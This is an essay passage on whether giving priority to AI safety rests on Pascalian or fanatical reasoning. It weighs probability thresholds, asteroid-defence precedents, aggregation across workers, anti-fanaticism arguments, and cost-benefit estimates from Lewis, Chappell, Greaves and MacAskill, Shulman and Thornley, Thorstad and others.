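Robert Wiblin had made a similar argument about campaign volunteers in *If elections aren’t a Pascal’s mugging, existential risk shouldn’t be either* (2012). He put a volunteer's chance of swinging a US presidential election between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. He guessed that a talented person's chance of averting a global catastrophic risk by working on it for a lifetime was only one or two orders of magnitude lower. That comes to between 1 in a million and 1 in a billion, at or below Lewis's later threshold.

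Of the examples, asteroid defence is the closest to work on AI, because it guards against extinction. Lewis put the rate of planet-killing impacts at about 10^-6 to 10^-7 per century, and lower still now that astronomers have looked for large asteroids on a collision course and found none. He thought most people were glad that someone was addressing the risk. But because his figure is at or below his own one-in-a-million threshold, the example shows at most that society accepts some work on risks that small, not where the threshold lies.

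Even that depends on why governments pay for the search. The National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) gave these approximate intervals between impacts, from which the chance per century follows:

| Diameter | Likely scale of damage | Average interval | Chance per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 m | Regional | 30,000 years | 1 in 300 |
| 1 km | Possible global catastrophe | 700,000 years | 1 in 7,000 |
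| 10 km | Mass extinction | 100 million years | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The US Congress first ordered a survey of near-Earth objects at least 1 kilometre across. In 2005 it told NASA to find 90% of those at least 140 metres across because, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General, objects of that size can devastate a region. Both surveys also detect planet-killers, but they target smaller objects too, whose impacts are much more likely. The programme is therefore weaker evidence than Lewis suggested of society's willingness to pay to reduce a risk of one in a million or less.

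### Slicing a risk

The National Research Council compared asteroid surveys to looking both ways before crossing the street. Lewis used the same habit to show a difficulty with any threshold. He took about 2,000 road injuries a year in the UK, a population of 70 million and one crossing per person per day, and assumed that not looking makes an injury 100 times as likely:

2,000 / (70,000,000 × 365) × 100 ≈ 8 in a million per crossing

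Someone who never looked before crossing the road would cross about 25,550 times in 70 years. They could expect 0.2 injuries, or about an 18% chance of at least one. A person who ignored every risk below 1 in 100,000 would see no reason to look before any particular crossing, even though the lifetime risk is an excellent reason to make a habit of looking.

The choice of time period can also determine whether a risk falls below a threshold. The EA Forum's topic page *Pascal's Mugging* points out that an existential risk of 1 in 100 per century is also a risk of 1 in 5.2 billion per minute. Under a threshold between those figures, people would ignore the same risk if it were stated per minute but not if it were stated per century.

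Lewis concluded that his line was too conservative. He suggested that a risk should not count as Pascalian if it reaches one in a million "on at least one reasonable way to slice it". Much then depends on which ways are reasonable, since an impact with a chance of 10^-7 per century has a chance of 10^-6 per thousand years. At least one limit is natural, since chances add up only if they are largely independent, like the chances of an accident at each road crossing. The promises of Pascal's muggers are not independent. If magic powers do not exist, every mugger is lying, and paying a million of them barely improves the odds.

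A commenter on Lewis's post proposed ignoring differences in probability only if they add up to less than some threshold over everything you will ever do. Wearing a seatbelt passes easily because the lifetime risk of dying in a car crash is about 1%, and looking before crossing the road passes too. Lewis's everyday examples therefore do not refute this rule. But someone who works to prevent extinction does not get a long series of separate trials, and the commenter expected one such person's chance of making the difference to be almost always below 1 in 1,000. A lifetime threshold of 1 in 1,000 would therefore allow ordinary prudence but rule out nearly every career in existential risk.

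### The size of a risk and one person's share

Those examples involve two probabilities, the chance that a disaster will happen and the chance that one person's effort will prevent it. A high chance of disaster does not mean that one person's effort is likely to prevent it. For example, if a man offered to prevent the next pandemic for five dollars, the fact that pandemics are common would not make his offer more believable.

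A risk can be much larger than one person's effect on it, as an invented example shows. If 10,000 people work on a 10% risk and together cut it by a tenth, to 9%, each accounts on average for a reduction of 0.01/10,000, or 10^-6, which is Lewis's threshold. If the risk is instead 0.1% and they again cut it by a tenth, the total reduction is 0.0001 and each person's average share is 10^-8. That share is a hundredth of Lewis's threshold, even though the risk is 1 in 1,000, the figure in the remark he was answering. The next recruit's share may be smaller than the average if earlier recruits have already done the most useful work.

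Rough estimates for AI-safety work fall on both sides of one in a million. The LessWrong post *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* estimates that one additional career reduces risk by 49 in a million, using a deliberately naive model that assumes a risk above 20%. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* (2026) puts the effect of the whole field, about 1,100 researchers, at 0.03 to 3 percentage points, depending almost entirely on one unmeasured assumption. Dividing by 1,100 gives 0.3 to 27 in a million per researcher.

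Another commenter raised with Lewis the natural worry that one person's chance of making a difference is negligible, however large the risk. The post contains an answer from safety engineering. Engineers design aircraft and buildings so that no single failure leads to disaster, so no single inspector matters much either. Success is a team effort in which each person's excellence makes a remote risk slightly more remote. Lewis hoped that "existential safety" could be similar work, though he thought the risks were much larger. On this view, the 10,000 people facing the 0.1% risk should count their effort together, and their joint reduction of 1 in 10,000 is well above the one-in-a-million threshold.

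A third commenter found this kind of aggregation "a bit arbitrary". The reason Wiblin had given for it was that a fixed threshold could mean that one person should avoid a project but a group of 100 should go ahead with it. If all 10,000 people refused because their own shares were too small, they would give up a reduction that they all thought worth having.

However, aggregation helps only if the field reduces the risk. Airlines have accident records that show what their inspectors and pilots achieve together. The one-tenth cut in the invented example is an assumption, and the size of the reduction is the most disputed figure for AI safety. Some work may even raise the risk. One commenter suggested ignoring any argument that supports an action and its opposite equally well, and gave the example of safety research done so far in advance that it might as easily speed up dangerous AI as make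 AI safer. Karnofsky had raised a similar worry about the Singularity Institute in 2012.

### Chappell's criterion

The philosopher Richard Chappell, commenting on Lewis's post, agreed that chances above one in a million are not Pascalian but thought that far smaller ones could also be acceptable. He argued that if the election were bigger, voting would stay equally worthwhile however small the chance of a decisive vote became, as long as that chance shrank only in proportion to the number of people affected. He said the same of a new asteroid-tracking programme with a one-in-a-trillion chance of averting extinction, provided that extensive observation and a sound statistical model supported the figure.

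Chappell considers a tiny probability Pascalian when it lacks this support and so is more or less made up and could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. He cited Karnofsky's Bayesian adjustment as a reason to discount such figures heavily. In *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, Rethink Priorities later defended a related rule that sometimes treats very small probabilities as zero when the evidence is too coarse to determine them.

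Another commenter explained why this matters for careers. Estimating the effect of a year of AI safety research might mean multiplying five guesses, each uncertain by a factor of ten. If the errors are independent and a factor of ten is one standard deviation, the product has a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.2, orders of magnitude. One standard deviation either side of a central estimate of 1 in 100,000 would then span about 1 in 17 million to 1 in 580, a range that includes Lewis's threshold of one in a million.

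Lewis agreed that weak support matters but wanted to account for it in the estimate, through a sceptical prior or a discount for distance from "solid epistemic ground". Someone who finds AI risk outlandish might reasonably cut the estimate by several orders of magnitude, but should then take the resulting "all things considered" figure at face value.

Discounting an estimate has the advantage of treating doubt as a matter of degree, but it can push the estimate below the threshold. If a worker first estimates 1 in 100,000 and discounts it by a factor of 1,000, the result is 10^-8. Lewis argued only that Pascalian worries are misplaced at one in a million or above, and he allowed that something different might be needed at probabilities such as 10^-60. His threshold therefore doesn't settle the case of 10^-8. Chappell's criterion gives a clear answer if that figure is well supported. If it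 is poorly supported, a worker who relies on Lewis must fall back on aggregation.

### Asteroids as a precedent for AI

Asteroid estimates have the kind of support Chappell asked for. The National Research Council reported about 940 near-Earth objects larger than 1 kilometre and an average collision rate of 1.6 × 10^-9 per object per year. Multiplying the two gives one impact in about 660,000 years, close to the 700,000 in the table. Craters on the Earth and the Moon provide a separate record of past impacts. Scientists know much less about the damage, and the Council had only very crude estimates of the size of asteroid that would cause a global catastrophe.

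Astronomers can also see their progress. They had found nearly 40,000 near-Earth objects by April 2025, according to ABC News' *Asteroid Day marks a decade of planetary defense progress* (2026). In 2022, NASA changed an asteroid's path by deliberately crashing a spacecraft into it. Each object astronomers track and rule out as a threat lowers the estimate of the remaining risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argued that the method used to estimate asteroid risk does not work for AI, because it extrapolates from thousands of small impacts in a purely physical system. They saw no useful class of past events for AI extinction and no theory from which to calculate its probability. They objected to basing government policy on such estimates, since policy needs a public justification, but allowed that forecasts might help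 private decision makers. Their criticism therefore does not rule out a donor's bet on AI safety, but it undermines any claim that the bet is as well grounded as asteroid defence.

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* (2026) adds that waiting may not do much to show whether an optimistic or a pessimistic model of AI is right. Another year without disaster can fit both models equally well, and so give no reason to prefer either. This holds only if the two models predict the same events before a catastrophe. If only one predicts warning signs, the presence or absence of those signs can still help distinguish them.

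Another kind of precedent relies on larger probabilities and ordinary stakes. Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, noted that the United States gave up about 4% of its economic output to address a Covid mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, even if future generations count for nothing. Neither the probabilities nor the stakes are extreme enough to make this argument Pascalian, but it still needs a defensible estimate of the risk and evidence that the spending would reduce it.

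### Causes that pass the threshold

Lewis accepted that a cause could pass his threshold without being the best one. He allowed that airlines might be too cautious, and that asteroid researchers might do more good elsewhere. But he argued that the reason would then be that the benefits did not justify the costs, not that the work was a case of Pascal's mugging. If AI and other existential risks turned out to be as unlikely as an asteroid impact, he would still work on the risk he had chosen, and he thought it plausible that such work would remain the best option. That would depend on how much the future is worth and what else a person could do.

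If only the roughly 8 billion people now alive count, reducing the chance of extinction by 10^-6 saves 8,000 lives in expectation, and reducing it by 10^-8 saves 80. At the $1,000 a life that Kaas assumed for international aid, a donor could save 8,000 lives with $8 million, or 80 with $80,000. Few people can give $8 million, but many professionals could give $80,000 over a career. On these numbers, someone who would reduce the risk by 10^-8 would need to give considerable weight to future generations before choosing AI safety over a well-paid job and regular donations.

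## Does giving priority to AI rest on fanaticism? The dispute from 2021 to 2026

A donor who values the future highly enough will choose AI safety even if the donation reduces the risk by only 10^-8 or 10^-20. This looks like fanaticism, the view that any chance, however tiny, of a good enough outcome is better than a certain modest good. Expected-value reasoning is fanatical whenever value has no upper limit, because a 1 in N chance of saving more than N lives always has a higher expected value than saving one for certain. The EA Forum's *Fanaticism* page notes that some people take this as a reason to reject fanatical theories, and perhaps longtermism with them.

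### Why fanaticism is hard to avoid

In 2021 Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas used a chain of gambles to show the drawbacks of rejecting fanaticism. Suppose you are certain of one more year of happy life, and someone offers you a 99.9% chance of ten years instead. Then they offer a slightly lower chance of a hundred years, and so on, with each trade multiplying the probability by 0.999 and the prize by ten. Each trade looks worth taking, but after about 700 of them your chance of getting anything is about a half, and after 50,000 it is about 1 in 5 × 10^21.

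If you accept every trade, you have swapped a guaranteed year of life for almost certain death. To avoid this, you must either turn down a vastly larger prize at some point because the chance of winning is 0.1% lower, or say that each gamble is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first.

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson concluded that fanaticism is the least bad option. His chain argument, as Rethink Priorities explains it, assumes that a large enough increase in the prize can always make up for some small drop in probability. Other arguments for fanaticism assume that the value of helping someone doesn't depend on what happens in places or times you can't affect. Many ways of avoiding fanaticism violate that assumption. If value has a ceiling, for example, an extra happy life counts for less in a world that already contains many, so the case for saving someone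 today could depend on how many people were happy in ancient Egypt.

In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Christian Tarsney (2023) relied on weaker assumptions. He considered people who always prefer some sure improvement to shifting a small enough probability from a bad outcome to a better one, however good the better one is. The table illustrates the problem using three equally likely states of the world. The numbers are happy years, and the person prefers one extra year in every state to any probability shift of one-third or less.

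| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose the baseline is 0, 4 and 4 years in three equally likely states. Option A raises the first state to 4 years, while option B adds one year in every state. Someone who ignores a one-third shift in probability prefers B to A. The same reasoning favours C over B and D over C, but D is certain to be worse than A. A third is not a tiny probability, but the same problem arises with a threshold of one in a million, over a million steps.

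Tarsney favoured a middle position, on which people may rationally have no settled preference in such cases, rather than concluding that everyone must be fanatical.

His result matters for AI because, in work on extinction risks, survival and extinction usually both have a substantial probability, and the work moves a little probability from extinction to survival. A rule of ignoring improbable outcomes therefore doesn't require anyone to ignore this work. Putting a ceiling on value may not either. If humanity is likely to survive and flourish, saving one more life would probably improve a world already close to the ceiling, so it would add almost no value. Someone who accepts a ceiling could therefore still prefer a tiny reduction in extinction risk to saving that life.

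### Greaves and MacAskill's two answers

In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill used distributing antimalarial bednets, at about $4,000 per life saved, as their benchmark for near-term good. They thought $1 billion of carefully targeted spending had at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. According to Elliott Thornley's *Paper summary* (2022), they also held that any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future lives is at least 10^24.

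Multiplying these figures shows how much depends on the size of the future.

| Lives that count | Number | Cost per life saved by AI spending |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 8 billion | $12,500 |
| Future lives, if humanity stays on Earth for a million years | 10^14 | $1 |
| Future lives, on Greaves and MacAskill's estimate | 10^24 | $10^-10 |

If only people now alive count, bednets are about three times as cost-effective as AI spending. If humanity lasts a million years on Earth, AI spending is 4,000 times as cost-effective as bednets, even with no space colonies or digital minds. Greaves and MacAskill's conclusion therefore doesn't depend on their largest numbers, though their estimate of the number of future lives does. They noted that even a 0.01% credence in humans settling the Milky Way adds at least 10^32 to the expected number of future lives. Their argument therefore includes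 a small probability in both its estimate of the spending's effect and its estimate of the future's size.

They considered fanaticism one of the most pressing objections and gave two answers. The first was that rejecting fanaticism also has implausible consequences, so perhaps people should accept it. The second was that the probabilities may not be small enough for the objection to apply, "at least at the societal level". For comparison, cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and people don't consider it fanatical to wear a helmet.

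If $1 billion buys a 1 in 100,000 chance, a $10,000 donation's proportional share is 1 in 10 billion, which Lewis considered reasonably Pascalian. The second answer therefore works for a government or a large foundation, but an individual donor must either think of the donation as part of a joint effort or rely on the first answer.

### Malde and Shah on the EA Forum

Two commenters debated these answers under Thornley's summary in the spring of 2022. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to the first answer, arguing that anyone who accepts fanaticism should do whatever most increases the chance of infinite value, such as looking for a way to prevent the heat death of the universe. He said that longtermists had not chosen their projects this way, so they should not try to persuade people by saying that fanaticism is fine.

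Jack Malde, who found the arguments for fanaticism very strong, replied that reducing existential risk probably was the best way to raise the chance of infinite value, whatever people's motives for doing it. He thought effective altruists would refuse to pay a Pascal's mugger, but he considered it fairly fanatical that many gave to long-term funds rather than GiveWell's charities.

Shah did not think it was fanatical to try to stop everyone from dying when there was a specific and not all that unlikely way it could happen. Malde answered that the risk might be high, but any one person could reduce it only very slightly. Shah replied that by that standard it is also fanatical to vote, to buy less chicken or to give $25 to a malaria charity, since $25 is very unlikely to trigger an extra distribution of bednets. He thought he was more likely to avert an existential catastrophe than to decide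 the next US presidential election with his vote. He also knew of nobody working on the problem who believed that $1 billion would reduce the risk by only 1 in 100,000.

Malde then said that someone who gives to GiveWell's charities for decades will probably save lives, while someone who spends a career on existential risk will probably not prevent a catastrophe. Shah asked why he was adding up one person's donations over many years but not the work of many people.

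Malde had found a real difference. At $4,000 a life, a person who gives $4,000 a year for 30 years can expect to save about 30 lives and is almost certain to save some. Few AI-safety careers offer similar assurance. But that assurance matters only if donors should care about making a difference themselves, and Tarsney argued that they should care instead about how things turn out. Shah's point about a specific mechanism is good evidence that the danger is real, but it doesn't show how much the next donation would reduce it.

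### The case without longtermism

Around the same time, some effective altruists proposed introducing newcomers to AI risk without discussing future generations. They argued that a 1% chance that everyone alive will be killed is alarming enough by ordinary standards. Ozy Brennan's *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* makes a similar case. Brennan asked people who worked in AI safety how likely humanity was to go extinct in the next decade, and they gave figures such as 10%, 20% or 50%, and sometimes 99%. Nobody gave a figure like 1 in 1 sextillion and defended it by pointing to the size of the future.

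These answers come from people who chose the job because they were worried, as Brennan acknowledged, and Brennan's own guess was about 1%. Other estimates are hard to compare because they cover different periods:

- In 2020 Toby Ord put the existential risk from AI at 10% over a century, or about 1% per decade if spread evenly.
- In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith put it at about 5% by 2070, and in 2022 he raised his estimate to above 10%.
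- In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment.

All of these estimates are far too high to be Pascalian, which supports Shah and Brennan on the size of the risk. However, their spread shows how poorly grounded they are, and, as a commenter who worked in AI safety pointed out to Brennan, none of them measures what one more person could achieve.

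In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley used the cost-benefit rules the US government already applies to road safety to ask whether it should pay for a set of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They tried to include the effect of this spending. They defined a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

- Taking Ord's figures of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war, the combined risk over a century is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%. Spread evenly, that is 1.85% per decade.
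- If a catastrophe kills 5 billion people out of 9 billion, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.
- They assumed that the measures would cost less than $400 billion over the decade and reduce the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. With 330 million Americans, that saves 0.001 × 5/9 × 330 million, or a little over 180,000 lives in expectation.
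- At $7 million a life, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, it is $646 billion, still well above the cost.

They considered a reduction of 0.5 percentage points more realistic. Using that figure, along with the department's main value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs. They calculated that about 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, so the case hardly depends on future generations.

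The weakest assumption is the 0.1-point reduction. To defend it, they asked readers to imagine a large set of worlds like ours and judged that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This thought experiment restates the estimate more vividly but adds no evidence for it. On their most cautious figures, the measures are not worthwhile if the reduction is below about 0.06 points.

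AI accounts for only about $10 billion of the cost, and Shulman and Thornley did not estimate its effect separately. On the same cautious figures, that $10 billion is worth spending if it reduces the decade's risk by about 1 in 65,000. To save lives as cheaply as bednets, it would have to reduce the risk by about 1 in 2,000, even counting the lives saved in every country. Shulman and Thornley therefore make a good case that a rich government should spend more on AI safety, but a donor who counts only present people would need a much more optimistic estimate of what the money achieves to choose it over bednets.

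### Thorstad and the 1% assumption

The philosopher David Thorstad objected to how longtermists defend their probabilities. In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), he described what he called the nontrivial probability gambit. When a critic says that a claim about the future is implausible and lacks evidence, the longtermist replies, without offering much new evidence, that the claim surely has at least some modest probability and that this is all the argument needs.

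One of his main examples was the time of perils hypothesis, which says that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to almost nothing and stay there for a very long time. If the risk instead stays at 20% a century, humanity can expect to last only about four more centuries after surviving this one. At 10 billion lives a century, that comes to 40 billion future lives. If people now alive are also counted, Greaves and MacAskill's $1 billion would then save a life for about $2,100, which would make it about twice as cost-effective as bednets rather than 4,000 times.

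Richard Chappell had argued that a 1% chance of the hypothesis is enough to keep the stakes high. The arithmetic supports this, since a 1% chance of 10^14 future lives is worth 10^12 lives, which brings the cost down to about $100 a life. But at 1 in 10,000, the hypothesis adds only 10 billion expected lives and changes little. With 10^24 lives at stake, even a one-in-a-billion chance would decide the matter, and the charge of fanaticism would then be much harder to answer.

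Thorstad thought the probability could easily be far below 1% because the hypothesis combines several strong claims: that risk is very high, that it will fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and that it will then stay low for perhaps a million years. He also pointed out that anyone can invent rival claims with enormous stakes, such as a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. The probabilities of incompatible claims can't add up to more than 1, so if there are many such claims, most must be very unlikely.

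He also warned that each use of the gambit lowers the expected value of the longtermist case. Longtermists rely on it for the time of perils, the size of future populations and fanaticism. If a case needed a dozen independent claims with a 1% chance each, the combined probability would be 10^-24, which would reduce 10^24 expected lives to one.

Chappell replied in the comments that Thorstad had misread him. He said that his 1% was an illustration, and that he was objecting to Thorstad's earlier paper calling the case for the time of perils "inconclusive" as if that were enough to dismiss it. He considered endless carols far less credible than the time of perils. Another commenter suggested that the real disagreement was over whether the hypothesis deserves a very low probability, and would side with Chappell if "very low" meant below about 1 in 10,000.

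Chappell is right that an inconclusive case can still justify action, and Thorstad is right that the 1% needs an argument. Their dispute matters less for the danger to people now alive, which doesn't depend on what happens in later centuries. In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, Chappell (2026) offered a minimal argument about AI itself. He wrote that no known barrier rules out artificial superintelligence, and that reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1% chance that it arrives within five years. A commenter on the post objected that it might arrive in any of many decades, so the probability for any particular one is very small. That would be a fair starting point for someone who knew nothing about AI, but it treats a decade of rapid progress like any other.

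### Rounding small probabilities down to zero

Rethink Priorities suggested that you may sometimes treat a one-in-a-billion chance as zero if your evidence is too coarse to distinguish the two. It compared such evidence to a ruler marked only in centimetres, which you can't use to tell whether a board is 10.4 or 10.6 centimetres wide.

This avoids choosing one fixed threshold for every decision. The philosopher Bradley Monton, for example, set his at about 1 in 2 quadrillion by asking what he would pay to play the St Petersburg game, in which someone flips a coin until it lands heads. The prize starts at $2 and doubles with each extra flip. Every possible length of game adds $1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. Monton was willing to pay $50, which amounts to ignoring games longer than 50 flips. Someone willing to pay $20 would have a threshold of about 1 in a million.

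Chappell's best counterexample to ignoring small probabilities is an asteroid on course to destroy the Earth. People can build a billion missiles, each with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of deflecting it. Together the missiles have about a 63% chance of success, but if everyone ignores probabilities below 1 in 100 million, nobody builds one. Rethink Priorities can answer that small probabilities should be rounded down when the evidence for them is poor, which doesn't apply here because the chances are known.

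It had more trouble answering a variation in which the evidence shows only that a missile's chance of success is between zero and 1 in 900 million. Rounding down then seems reckless. Its strongest reply was that people may act on the higher figure, because wasting a missile is much less serious than losing the Earth. But this lets the stakes influence which probability people use, and rounding down was supposed to limit that influence.

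Rethink Priorities thought it more reasonable to round tiny probabilities down to zero when remote possibilities point in both directions, such as when terrorists might steal the missile and use it to steer an asteroid toward the Earth. It did not claim that the probability of an AI catastrophe is tiny, and its argument applies more to particular projects. If a project might slightly reduce the danger and is unlikely to increase it, the reply about the missile supports going ahead. If the project might just as easily speed up dangerous AI, neither going ahead nor holding back is clearly safer, and treating its tiny effects as zero is easier to defend.

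Patrick Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, proposed letting people ignore outlandish possibilities instead of improbable ones. He compared a stranger who promises to save a quadrillion people by magic with a warlord who will release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn a week from now. Both outcomes are unlikely, but only snow fits our understanding of the world. Under Kaczmarek's proposal, people may ignore an outcome if it happens only in models of the world that they scarcely believe. Anyone who gives real weight to a model in which AI could cause extinction therefore can't ignore that risk on these grounds. A galaxy of 10^45 digital lives, the largest future that Greaves and MacAskill list, is harder to classify, since it breaks no known law of physics but requires much technology that nobody has built.
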